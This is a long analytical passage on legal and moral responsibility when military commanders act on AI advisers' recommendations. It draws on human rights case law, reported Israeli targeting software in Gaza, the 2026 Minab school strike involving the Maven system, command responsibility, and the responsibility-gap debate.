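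*Isayeva v. Russia* (2005) concerned the February 2000 bombing of Katyr-Yurt, a village in Chechnya. According to the Russian government's account in the ICRC's online casebook, more than 1,000 well-armed fighters had captured the village. The applicant lost her son and three nieces in the bombing. According to the facts in *Abuyeva and Others v. Russia* (2010), a later European Court of Human Rights case about the same attack, the village held up to 25,000 people, including displaced people. Federal commanders had information that fighters might come, but the authorities had not told the residents.

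In *Isayeva*, the Court accepted that Russia had a legitimate aim and could use the army against the fighters. It found a violation because Russia had not planned and carried out the operation with the necessary care for civilians. It saw no evidence that the planners had given significant weight to the danger of using heavy bombs in a populated area. Russia had not declared an emergency in Chechnya or formally departed from its Convention duties, so the Court applied peacetime standards. Its reasoning therefore does not carry over directly to a war between states.

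The 2004 Beslan school siege is closer to the case of an unguarded building. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a human rights law blog, reports that attackers held more than 800 children and 300 adults for three days, and that 331 people died when explosions shook the gymnasium and security forces stormed the school. The authorities had received specific information about a planned attack in the area. According to Irish Legal News' *Russians suffered article 2 violations over Beslan failings, rules Strasbourg*, the Court found that the authorities had not increased security at the school or warned the school or the public. It held unanimously that Russia had violated its duty to prevent the threat to life.

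In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found, by five votes to two, violations in the planning and control of a rescue operation and in the use of lethal force. It criticised the lack of clear lines of command and accountability and the failure to plan for necessary equipment. The Court accepted the decision to use lethal force but not the use of indiscriminate weapons. It thus deferred to the authorities on whether to act, but closely examined how they had prepared.

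*Smith v. Ministry of Defence* (2013) concerned choices about military resources. Families of British soldiers killed in Iraq sued the ministry, in some cases over lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers that gave poor protection against roadside bombs. The UK Supreme Court held that the European Convention on Human Rights protects soldiers serving abroad. By four votes to three, it allowed the claims to go to trial, without deciding whether the ministry was at fault.

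Lord Hope, for the majority, thought Article 2 claims would fail if they concerned high-level decisions closely tied to policy, or the conduct of people in direct contact with the enemy. Planning, training and equipment fell in a middle ground that courts might examine, while giving the armed forces a wide margin of discretion. Courts are likely to defer to a commander who redeploys a team under fire. The earlier decision to give him an untested adviser, or to send him with too few troops to carry out his orders, could fall within the middle ground.

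In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a UN-protected enclave where Dutch peacekeepers had a compound. In 2013 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the state's liability for the deaths of three men whom the peacekeepers had made leave the compound. The state had argued that courts should show great restraint in reviewing peacekeeping missions. The judges rejected this argument, but said that a court must take into account that decisions in wartime are made under great pressure.

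In 2019 the same court held the state liable to relatives of about 350 other men who had been in the compound. The peacekeepers had not given these men the choice of staying. The court estimated that they would have had a 10% chance of escaping the Bosnian Serb forces if they had stayed, so it limited the state's liability to 10% of the damages. Claims about the failure to defend the enclave did not succeed, largely because the peacekeepers were then under UN command. The rulings are therefore stronger authority on sending people out of a place of relative safety than on giving up ground.

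The 10% ruling also shows how a court can deal with uncertainty about whether a site would have survived. In the earlier four-building example, a building had a 50% chance of surviving with three teams guarding it and no chance without guards. If a court applied the same reasoning to a wrongful withdrawal from that building, it might award half the damages. The court would first have to find that the withdrawal was wrongful, and the lost chance of survival does not prove that.

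### A hospital left unguarded on software advice

Suppose one of the commander's four buildings is a working hospital in his own country. The adviser recommends posting no teams there, the commander agrees, and fighters enter and kill patients. The fighters have committed a grave violation. The commander has not attacked anyone, so the proportionality rule does not apply to his decision.

Whether the commander's side breached its own duties depends mainly on what it knew and what else it could have done. If he had a credible report of a planned raid on the hospital, *Tagayeva* suggests that a court would ask why no one increased security or warned the staff. If the attack was a surprise and every team was already fighting, *Osman* and *Smith* suggest that a court would defer to his judgement. The human rights test includes what the authorities ought to have known, so the state could not defend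 itself merely by showing that he never noticed the hospital was unguarded.

The commander did not need to redo the software's calculations. Commanders have always relied on intelligence officers whose work they could not repeat, and the law does not forbid relying in the same way on a forecast from a system with known and acceptable error rates. But he had to consider for himself that the building was a hospital with people inside, and whether he had any information about it that the software lacked. He also had to consider which precautions were still possible without guards, such as warning the staff, moving patients or keeping a road open for ambulances. A plan that shows only troop movements does not address any of these points.

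He should also have had a reason for preferring the other three buildings. The law does not rank a hospital above every other building when a commander allocates forces, so the hospital's special protection alone does not determine which buildings he should have protected. If the other three were apartment blocks full of families, leaving the hospital exposed might be a reasonable choice between lives. A court would have more reason to question the decision if one of them was an empty office that the software ranked higher because of an old database entry.

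No court has decided how thoroughly a commander must check an adviser's proposal to leave a site unguarded, or whether Article 58 can ever require armed guards. It is also uncertain how far human rights law applies abroad. In 2021, in *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, the European Court held that a state largely lacks jurisdiction outside its own territory during the active phase of fighting between states. In 2025 it found that people affected by Russia's attacks in Ukraine did fall within Russia's jurisdiction. That ruling concerned people harmed by a state's own attacks, so it does not settle what a foreign commander owes to patients whom he fails to protect from someone else's attacks.

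## What is known from Gaza and Iran

The best-documented wartime uses of AI advisers involve attacks, so they show how people rely on such software but not how it would divide guards among buildings. In Gaza, Israeli commanders reportedly decided in advance how many civilians a strike could kill, and officers applied that number to targets that software had helped find. In Iran, US missiles destroyed a school that a military database still listed as a naval facility. Much of the public information about both cases comes from anonymous officers and officials.

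### What Gospel, Lavender and Fire Factory do

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military described it on its website in November 2023 as a tool that quickly extracts intelligence and passes a recommendation to a human analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet before the war that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software produced 100 a day.

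In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war for a report on Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one stage listed as many as 37,000 people. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed person entered his family home.

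Bloomberg's Marissa Newman reported in July 2023 that Fire Factory, which plans raids, takes targets the military has already approved, calculates the munitions needed, ranks the targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. Of the three tools, it comes closest to advising on force allocation, because it divides a limited number of aircraft among many tasks. But Newman's report appeared three months before the war, so it describes the tool's purpose and doesn't show how Israel used it in Gaza.

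An early mistake could pass through the later stages. If Lavender wrongly lists a man and an officer approves him, a planner using Fire Factory would see an approved target at a known address. The flight schedule would give the planner no reason to ask whether the man was a fighter.

Palantir, the American company behind the system used in Iran, denies building Gospel or Lavender, according to Paro and Yirak's podcast notes in *Palantalk*.

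### Reported casualty allowances and review times

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the military let officers kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant whom Lavender had listed. On several occasions, it reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. They drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records.

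The allowance was a maximum for each strike, and many strikes may have endangered fewer people, but it did not limit the total. Kingsley and colleagues also reported a daily cap of 500 endangered civilians, which 25 strikes at the maximum would have reached. The military dropped that cap after two days. The lack of a daily cap matters more when software finds targets quickly, because officers can carry out many more strikes at the maximum.

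Senior people set these numbers, and lower-ranking officers applied them. As with the American cut-off values, staying under the limit did not make a strike lawful, so officers still had to judge whether each strike was proportionate. Abraham's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that he was male, which would have left little time to judge proportionality.

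At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The same sources said that an earlier check of several hundred names found that about 10% were errors. If that rate held for the whole list, the military's own check would have rejected about 3,700 of the people on it. The size of the list does not show how many of those people the military attacked.

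Applying the allowance also required an estimate of how many people were in a building. One of Abraham's sources said that if the military believed half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. Even if the estimate for the neighbourhood was right, the count for a particular house could be badly wrong. If one house was empty and the one next door had taken in the neighbours, the software would count five people in each, and an officer with a limit of five could approve a strike on a house with ten or more people inside.

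### Israel's account and the strength of the evidence

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts examine each target independently and officers assess proportionality for each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

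The claims about Gaza rest on evidence of different kinds:

| Claim | Evidence | Israel's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel recommends structures as targets | The military's own website | Confirms it, and says a person makes the identification |
| Lavender listed up to 37,000 people | Anonymous officers | Says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name | Anonymous officers | Says analysts examine each target independently |
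| Officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Mostly anonymous interviews in two investigations, and military records | Accepts that its rules changed after 7 October, and says they complied with the law |
| Fire Factory assigns and schedules strikes | Israeli officials speaking to Bloomberg before the war | Says people approve the targets and the plans |

The casualty allowance is the best supported of the contested claims, because two groups of journalists reported similar numbers and one group had documents. The claim about review time has weaker support, because six officers cannot speak for every unit and 20 seconds may describe only the busiest weeks. Israel's denial and the officers' testimony conflict less than they seem to, since Lavender could officially be a database and still work as a target list if tired analysts accepted its entries. The system's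 logs would show how long each analyst had a name open and how often analysts rejected one, but Israel has not published them.

### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher death toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. Bloomberg reported in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, published by the Los Angeles Times, that two US Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

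On the evidence so far, those who approved the strike on the school in Minab thought they were attacking a military site. No published account suggests that anyone knowingly accepted the school's destruction to achieve some other aim. American forces attacked from a distance, using a target list they had prepared beforehand, rather than fighting a ground battle in a city with a commander moving troops between buildings.

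The error began with an old record. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes 2013 satellite images that show the school and an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times, an image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* established that the school was also easy to find online.

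In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military reviewed the building several times without anyone updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors criticised the programme in 2020.

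As war approached, analysts could not recheck every record. They started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones until last, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, a summary of CNN's reporting. The order made some sense because missile launchers move. But a building's use can change, and an analyst who checks only whether the building is still there will miss the change.

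The target-development software had alerts showing that records needed fresh verification. Three people told CNN that senior commanders set these alerts aside and approved the strikes. Two of the sources in a later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had examined the targets beforehand, so 86 seconds is not the time they spent on each one. However, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the demand for an overwhelming first day had left less time to finalise the list.

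### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources and lets staff plan strikes in one program. It can suggest targets and rank ways of attacking them. The US military had used it in combat before, including in February 2024, when Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer said that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about particular American strikes.

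Before the attack on Iran, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other possible targets. It became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. The slower process had also given people time to notice something odd, although several earlier reviews of the building had not corrected its classification.

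The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. If the officials are right, staff showed automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

Maven's test scores would not have revealed the error at Minab, because they measure how well it recognises objects in images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. At Minab, the coordinates may have been accurate, but the record of what the building was for was years out of date, and even a system that recognised every building correctly could pass on that mistake.

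Accounts also differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder reports that Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes its role as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account traces the Minab recommendation to Claude.

### Fewer people to check for civilians

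After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They mapped the civilians around a target, assessed whether anyone was present and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of these units. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports an original staff of about 200, and people who spoke to Bloomberg said fewer than 20 remained. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one.

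No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, but commanders could skip them without breaking a rule.

Even if someone had asked for a review, the cuts would have slowed it. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in about 17 hours each. One person would have needed 167 hours, or about three weeks of eight-hour days without a day off. It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. A reviewer who compared recent images with older ones would probably have noticed the new walls and entrance, but one who relied on the official record would have seen the site listed as a naval facility.

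### What each party says

Centcom's commander, Adm. Brad Cooper, said on 11 March that advanced AI tools help staff to sift data in seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Centcom declined to comment on whether AI had played a role at Minab. Cooper's statement can be true even if everything the anonymous officials described is also true, because a commander who approves a target makes the final decision even if he learns nothing about the building except what he sees on the screen.

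A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for supplying sound data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Its chief technology officer has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Paro and Yirak. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of Maven's data, but added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. Palantir may therefore be right about its contract, and officers at Centcom may still have believed that Maven was checking the data for them.

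Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the people who built the target lists over many years. They thought AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared satellite images or found the school with an internet search. Their account of where the error began is fair, but it appeared in March, before Bloomberg reported that staff had expected Maven to catch such errors. Software could have caught this one only if someone had given it that task.

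The anonymous accounts also differ on where the main failure occurred. If staff trusted Maven and saw no warning, they may not have realised that the record was old. If commanders saw the alerts that CNN describes and approved the targets anyway, they knew that some of the intelligence was out of date, though not that one of the buildings was a school. Both accounts could be correct about different people. An inquiry would need to establish who saw which alert and whether the Minab record had one.

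In the second version, the commanders accepted a risk of mistaken strikes across the whole target list. If one record in 100 was seriously wrong, a commander who approved 1,000 targets without rechecking them should have expected about ten mistaken strikes, without knowing where they would fall. In Gaza, officers reportedly had a written limit on the civilian deaths they could accept. There is no report that anyone in the Iran campaign estimated how many mistakes the faster schedule would cause.

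A UN fact-finding mission went further than American officials have, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covers Minab and a separate strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said the United States did not take every feasible step to check whether it was aiming at a military site, a lapse that "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The Pentagon declined to comment.

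Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International also called the strike unlawful, and said Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Iran had allowed a school to operate beside a Revolutionary Guard base, which raises the question of whether it met its own duties as a defender, but the United States still had to check which building it was about to hit.

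President Trump at first blamed Iran. Asked in March why he was the only official in his administration doing so, he said he did not know enough about it, according to The New York Times (2026). In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

### The unreleased investigation

The officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which pointed to an American strike. In March, Hegseth announced a command investigation under a general from outside Centcom. The general submitted findings to Centcom in April, according to Cohen, and Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation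 Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

The general's independence was limited because he reported his findings to the command that had carried out the strike. A third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources said that this review almost always follows a noteworthy strike and could have run alongside the investigation. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the review, and that the delay came from tracing failures that went back years.

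Centcom also restricted access to the interviews with those involved in the strike. Cohen's sources said that this withheld useful lessons from commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran. They linked the secrecy to what happened a year earlier, when the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and its director then lost his job.

According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, people familiar with the plans said in October that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, and the 30 days would not begin until it ends.

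The report had still not appeared in late November, after the elections, according to Paro and Yirak. Accounts published by then do not name anyone the military has disciplined for the strike. *Trump says Hegseth doing ‘a very good job’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Hegseth remained in office in early November with Trump's public support. The Democrats, who won control of both chambers of Congress, have promised to investigate his handling of the war, according to the same article. A Republican congressman has separately proposed impeaching him. One article of that resolution, quoted in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), connects the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection. The United States had announced no compensation for the families by early October, according to the journalist Jeremy Scahill in WBOI's *New report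 details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

### When each check depends on another

Many people were involved in the strike, which the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described as the result of many small decisions. Under American doctrine, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews may all take part. Several of these people would have worked from the same record, so they would not have been independent checks on its accuracy. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard's navy has no obvious reason to object, and a launch crew receives only coordinates.

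An invented example shows how much protection can be lost when reviewers rely on an earlier approval. Suppose five people must sign off on a record, and each has an even chance of noticing that it is wrong. If they check independently, all five will miss the error about 3% of the time. If only the first compares the record with new images and the other four rely on his approval, the error gets through half the time, even though all five have still signed.

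At Minab, each party could say that someone else should have caught the mistake. The analyst had recorded what he or she saw in 2019. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale data, while Palantir regarded the data as the government's responsibility. The civilian-harm team could not object to the target because nobody had shown it to them. The commanders had the authority to stop and recheck the list, so they have less of an excuse than the others if they did set the alerts aside, but the account of what they saw still rests on anonymous sources.

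A company defending four buildings could fail in a similar way without anyone firing a missile. Its adviser lists a school as empty. The commander assumes the data keeper has updated the list, the data keeper is waiting for a report from the nearest platoon, and the platoon leader assumes headquarters already knows about the families sleeping there. Nobody corrects the list, so the company follows the adviser's recommendation to move the guards elsewhere.

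Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Centcom has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes could prevent another Minab if the software has access to notes like the one from 2019. They also give staff more reason to assume that Maven will warn them, so the military needs to tell staff which errors Maven can't detect and who must look for them.

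## How responsibility can be divided

Suppose one of the company commander's four buildings is a clinic. The AI adviser recommends leaving it unguarded, the commander accepts, and the enemy destroys it. An inquiry then finds that the software gave the clinic a weight of 0.6 and each of the other buildings a weight of 1. A developer outside the armed force had entered 0.6 as the default for every medical building, expecting a staff officer to replace it before the battle, but no one did.

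People and institutions may ask who was responsible, for different reasons. The patients' families may want to know who did wrong, and a prosecutor whether anyone committed a crime. The army will ask whether anyone neglected a duty, and a court hearing a compensation claim will ask whether the state broke its obligations. The answers can differ because each depends on different facts.

### Blame, crime, discipline and the state

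Devitt (2022), writing about military teams that include AI, draws on earlier philosophers to set out when a person is morally to blame for harm. The person must have been free to decide, understood the situation and been able to act. His conduct must also have been faulty and a significant cause of the harm. He was reckless if he foresaw the harm and did nothing to prevent it, and negligent if he never considered that harm was likely. A person misinformed by others is not to blame unless his own actions kept him from learning the truth.

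It is hard to show that the developer's default caused the harm. In the earlier example of 12 teams and an attack on all four buildings, any weight below 1 leads to the same plan, so replacing 0.6 with 0.9 would not have helped the clinic. If a staff officer had entered 1.2, four teams would have guarded the clinic and another building would have had no guards. The inquiry therefore has to establish what weight a well-informed officer would have chosen.

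Criminal liability requires conduct that was an offence at the time, the state of mind that the offence specifies, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The fighters who destroyed the clinic may have committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, does not list leaving a clinic unguarded as a war crime. The commander could be an accomplice if he withdrew the guards to help the attackers, but nothing in this case suggests that he did.

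National military law can go further. The US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to shamefully abandon, in the presence of the enemy, a place one has a duty to defend. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the abandonment was shameful if the commander moved the guards to three other buildings he also had orders to hold.

An armed force can discipline someone for breaking a procedure without proving a crime. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to an account that Devitt quotes, the military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, using measures such as removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. To discipline anyone over the clinic, the force would need a rule that someone must replace the default weights, and evidence of whose job that was. If there was no such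 rule, investigators should ask who ought to have written one.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation if it violates the Protocol. The state could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that a private company wrote the software, because its own officers accepted the software and acted on the plan. Lawfare argues similarly that mistakes in choosing the Minab target would not excuse the United States. A claimant must still prove that the state broke an obligation, and the loss of the clinic alone does not prove that it failed to take feasible precautions.

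### Command responsibility and its limits

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for subordinates' crimes that he failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* applies it to a military commander when forces under his effective command and control commit crimes within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction. He must have known about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution. The crimes must also have resulted from his failure to control the forces properly. Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* adds that the failure must be gross.

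The clinic case does not meet the basic condition, because the fighters who destroyed the clinic were not the commander's forces. Article 28 therefore does not make him responsible for their crimes, even though he sent the guards elsewhere. It would apply if he had posted guards at the clinic and they had murdered patients.

A prosecutor also cannot treat the AI adviser as a subordinate, because Article 28 applies only when subordinates commit crimes, and the Court can try only human beings. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* describes a wider duty, under the Protocol, to prevent violations by troops and by other people under a commander's control. That duty may cover a contractor who runs the adviser in the command post, but not the program itself. A bad recommendation is therefore not a crime that the commander failed to prevent.

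Command responsibility still matters when a commander's officers use software to carry out unlawful attacks. If the commander received a system log showing that they approved each target within seconds, and kept receiving reports of dead civilians, he would find it hard to claim that he had no reason to suspect them. A log that the developers designed for checking the software could therefore become evidence of what the commander should have known.

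Civilian superiors, such as a defence minister or the head of a software company, come under a separate part of Article 28. As quoted in *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, a legal database entry, it requires that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. This is harder to prove than that he should have known. The head of the company that made the adviser would not be liable in any case, because entering a default of 0.6 is not a crime.

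Many prosecutions would have to take place in national courts, where the law varies. Case Matrix Network's *ICL Guidelines Command Responsibility* found that at least 16 of the International Criminal Court's then 123 member states had national laws containing all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders. At least 50 other states had various provisions for punishing commanders or other people in authority.

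### "Necessary and reasonable measures" in the Bemba case

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese militia, the MLC, which fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted him as a commander for murder, rape and pillage by his troops and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The appeal judges reversed the conviction in June 2018 by three votes to two. They acquitted him of the remaining charges, mainly because the trial judges had made errors in deciding that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

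The International Criminal Court's appeal judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) links a commander's duty to his actual power to prevent or punish crimes. A court cannot blame him for failing to do something he had no power to do, and must consider what he knew or should have known at the time. It must also identify what he should have done in the circumstances, rather than simply compare the crimes with a list of things he might have done. He does not have to take every conceivable measure regardless of whether it is feasible or proportionate.

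The Bemba standard guards against a kind of hindsight that AI advisers could make more common. If an adviser stores 50 rejected plans, a prosecutor can point to 50 things the commander might have done, but must still show which one he should have chosen, given what he knew. In the clinic case, the commander could not have put four teams at every building, because he had only 12 in total. He could have warned the clinic's staff if he had ten minutes and a working radio. Article 28 does not cover his decision, but the distinction between what he could and could not have done is a fair guide to moral blame and discipline.

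The International Criminal Court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors by the trial judges. One was that they counted moving soldiers away from civilians among the measures available to Bemba, though nobody had told him he would have to defend himself on that point. The appeal judges objected to the lack of notice. They did not rule that the law can never require a commander to redeploy troops, so the case is not authority for that claim.

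The appeal judges also found that the trial judges were wrong to fault Bemba for how little the inquiries he ordered achieved. They held that poor execution by others does not necessarily make a commander's measures inadequate. A commander who ordered his staff to replace every default weight, and reasonably believed that they had done so, could make a similar argument.

The judgment is a weaker guide because two judges dissented. They found no error in the trial judges' conclusion that Bemba's measures fell far short of what he could have done. They thought the majority had accepted his account of his difficulties uncritically and looked at only a fraction of the evidence. The judges disagreed largely about how far an appeal court should defer to a trial court's findings of fact. A future court could apply the same standard to a commander's logs and convict him.

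### The commander answers for all of it

Armed forces often say that responsibility rests with whoever holds command, whether a person or a machine carries out the order. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, accepts that this is often true but argues that practice falls short of the principle. The principle is attractive because everyone knows in advance who will have to explain the decision, and the commander has a reason to question the plan. It also fits the legal position that Blanchard and Bruun describe, in which responsibility for legal judgements cannot pass from people to a machine.

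But the commander in the clinic case did not choose the default and may have had no way to see it. Holland Michel argues that it is unreasonable to hold someone responsible for harm from a machine error that he could not have detected or allowed for. Blaming the commander alone would also do little to prevent similar losses, because the software would still weight clinics at 0.6 for every other company using it.

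A defender of the principle can reply that a commander has duties because of his role, whether or not he did anything wrong. Devitt cites the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which separates role responsibility, a duty that comes with a position, from moral and legal responsibility. On this view, the commander must explain the order, report the loss and help to put things right, even if nobody should punish him. He could also have noticed that a clinic was about to lose its guards without seeing the number 0.6, provided the map labelled it as a clinic.

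The reply is right about the duty to explain, but it does not make the commander blameworthy for someone else's number. He deserves blame for failing to do what he could have done, such as asking why the clinic was ranked last or warning its staff. He deserves less blame if the screen showed the clinic as "building 4" and he had 90 seconds to decide, and he could then reasonably ask who designed the display.

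### Nobody can fairly answer for it

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that makers and users normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns from experience, it may behave in ways that neither could foresee, so it would be unfair to blame either. He called this the responsibility gap. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He considered the programmer, the officer who orders the weapon's use and the machine itself, and concluded that none of them could fairly be blamed for a war crime the weapon caused. He thought it would be wrong to use such weapons, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

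The Prindle Institute (2026) extended the idea to the school at Minab, suggesting that small errors could accumulate and make it hard to tell who was responsible. But people may still be responsible even if they are hard to identify.

The default in the clinic case is a poor example of a gap for the same reason. A developer typed 0.6, a staff officer did not replace it, and someone accepted the software without asking for a list of its defaults. Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that AI systems contain the choices of the people who design them, and that many of those choices involve values. The number looks like the machine's own judgement only if nobody recorded where it came from. An armed force that keeps no such records can create an apparent gap and benefit from it.

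Supporters of the gap argument can change the example. Suppose the adviser is a language model that ranks ministries above clinics because of a pattern in its training text. Nobody chose that ranking, a reasonable set of tests missed it, and the commander had no reason to suspect it. Holland Michel writes that no one can be blamed for failing to fix a problem that no one knew about. The developer, the testers and the commander might then all have acted properly, even though the clinic was destroyed.

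There may be nobody to blame in that version, but the same is true of some accidents without AI, such as the failure of a well-maintained radio. The decision to field the software still needs to be examined. If the officer who approved it knew that its preferences were unpredictable, he risked other people's lives and must justify doing so. If thorough tests gave him good reason to trust it, he may be blameless too. Even then, the force has a duty to find out what happened and correct the software, and the state may have to compensate the victims if it broke an obligation.

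An AI adviser could also save more buildings overall while leaving fewer people answerable for those that are lost. Holland Michel treats these as separate effects, so evidence that a system reduces harm does not show that its users will answer for the harm that remains. Anyone who thinks a responsibility gap is a reason to ban a system, as Sparrow did for autonomous weapons, would have to say how many more buildings they would accept losing to avoid that gap.

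### The nearest person takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a different problem, in which the person blamed had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the human operator can similarly take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

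Devitt applies the idea to soldiers who work with AI and gives a civilian example. An experimental Uber self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The year before, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its engineers had also made the safety settings less sensitive because frequent alerts distracted the drivers. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Devitt reports that the driver, not Uber, bore the legal liability.

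The driver had also been on her phone. Devitt accepts that if she had been watching the road, she could have seen Herzberg and taken control. The main difficulty with the crumple-zone argument is that the person nearest the harm is sometimes the last person with a chance to prevent it. A company commander also has more power than a test driver. He can reject the plan, ask for another or send a team back to the clinic, so it would be odd to call him a mere component of the system he commands.

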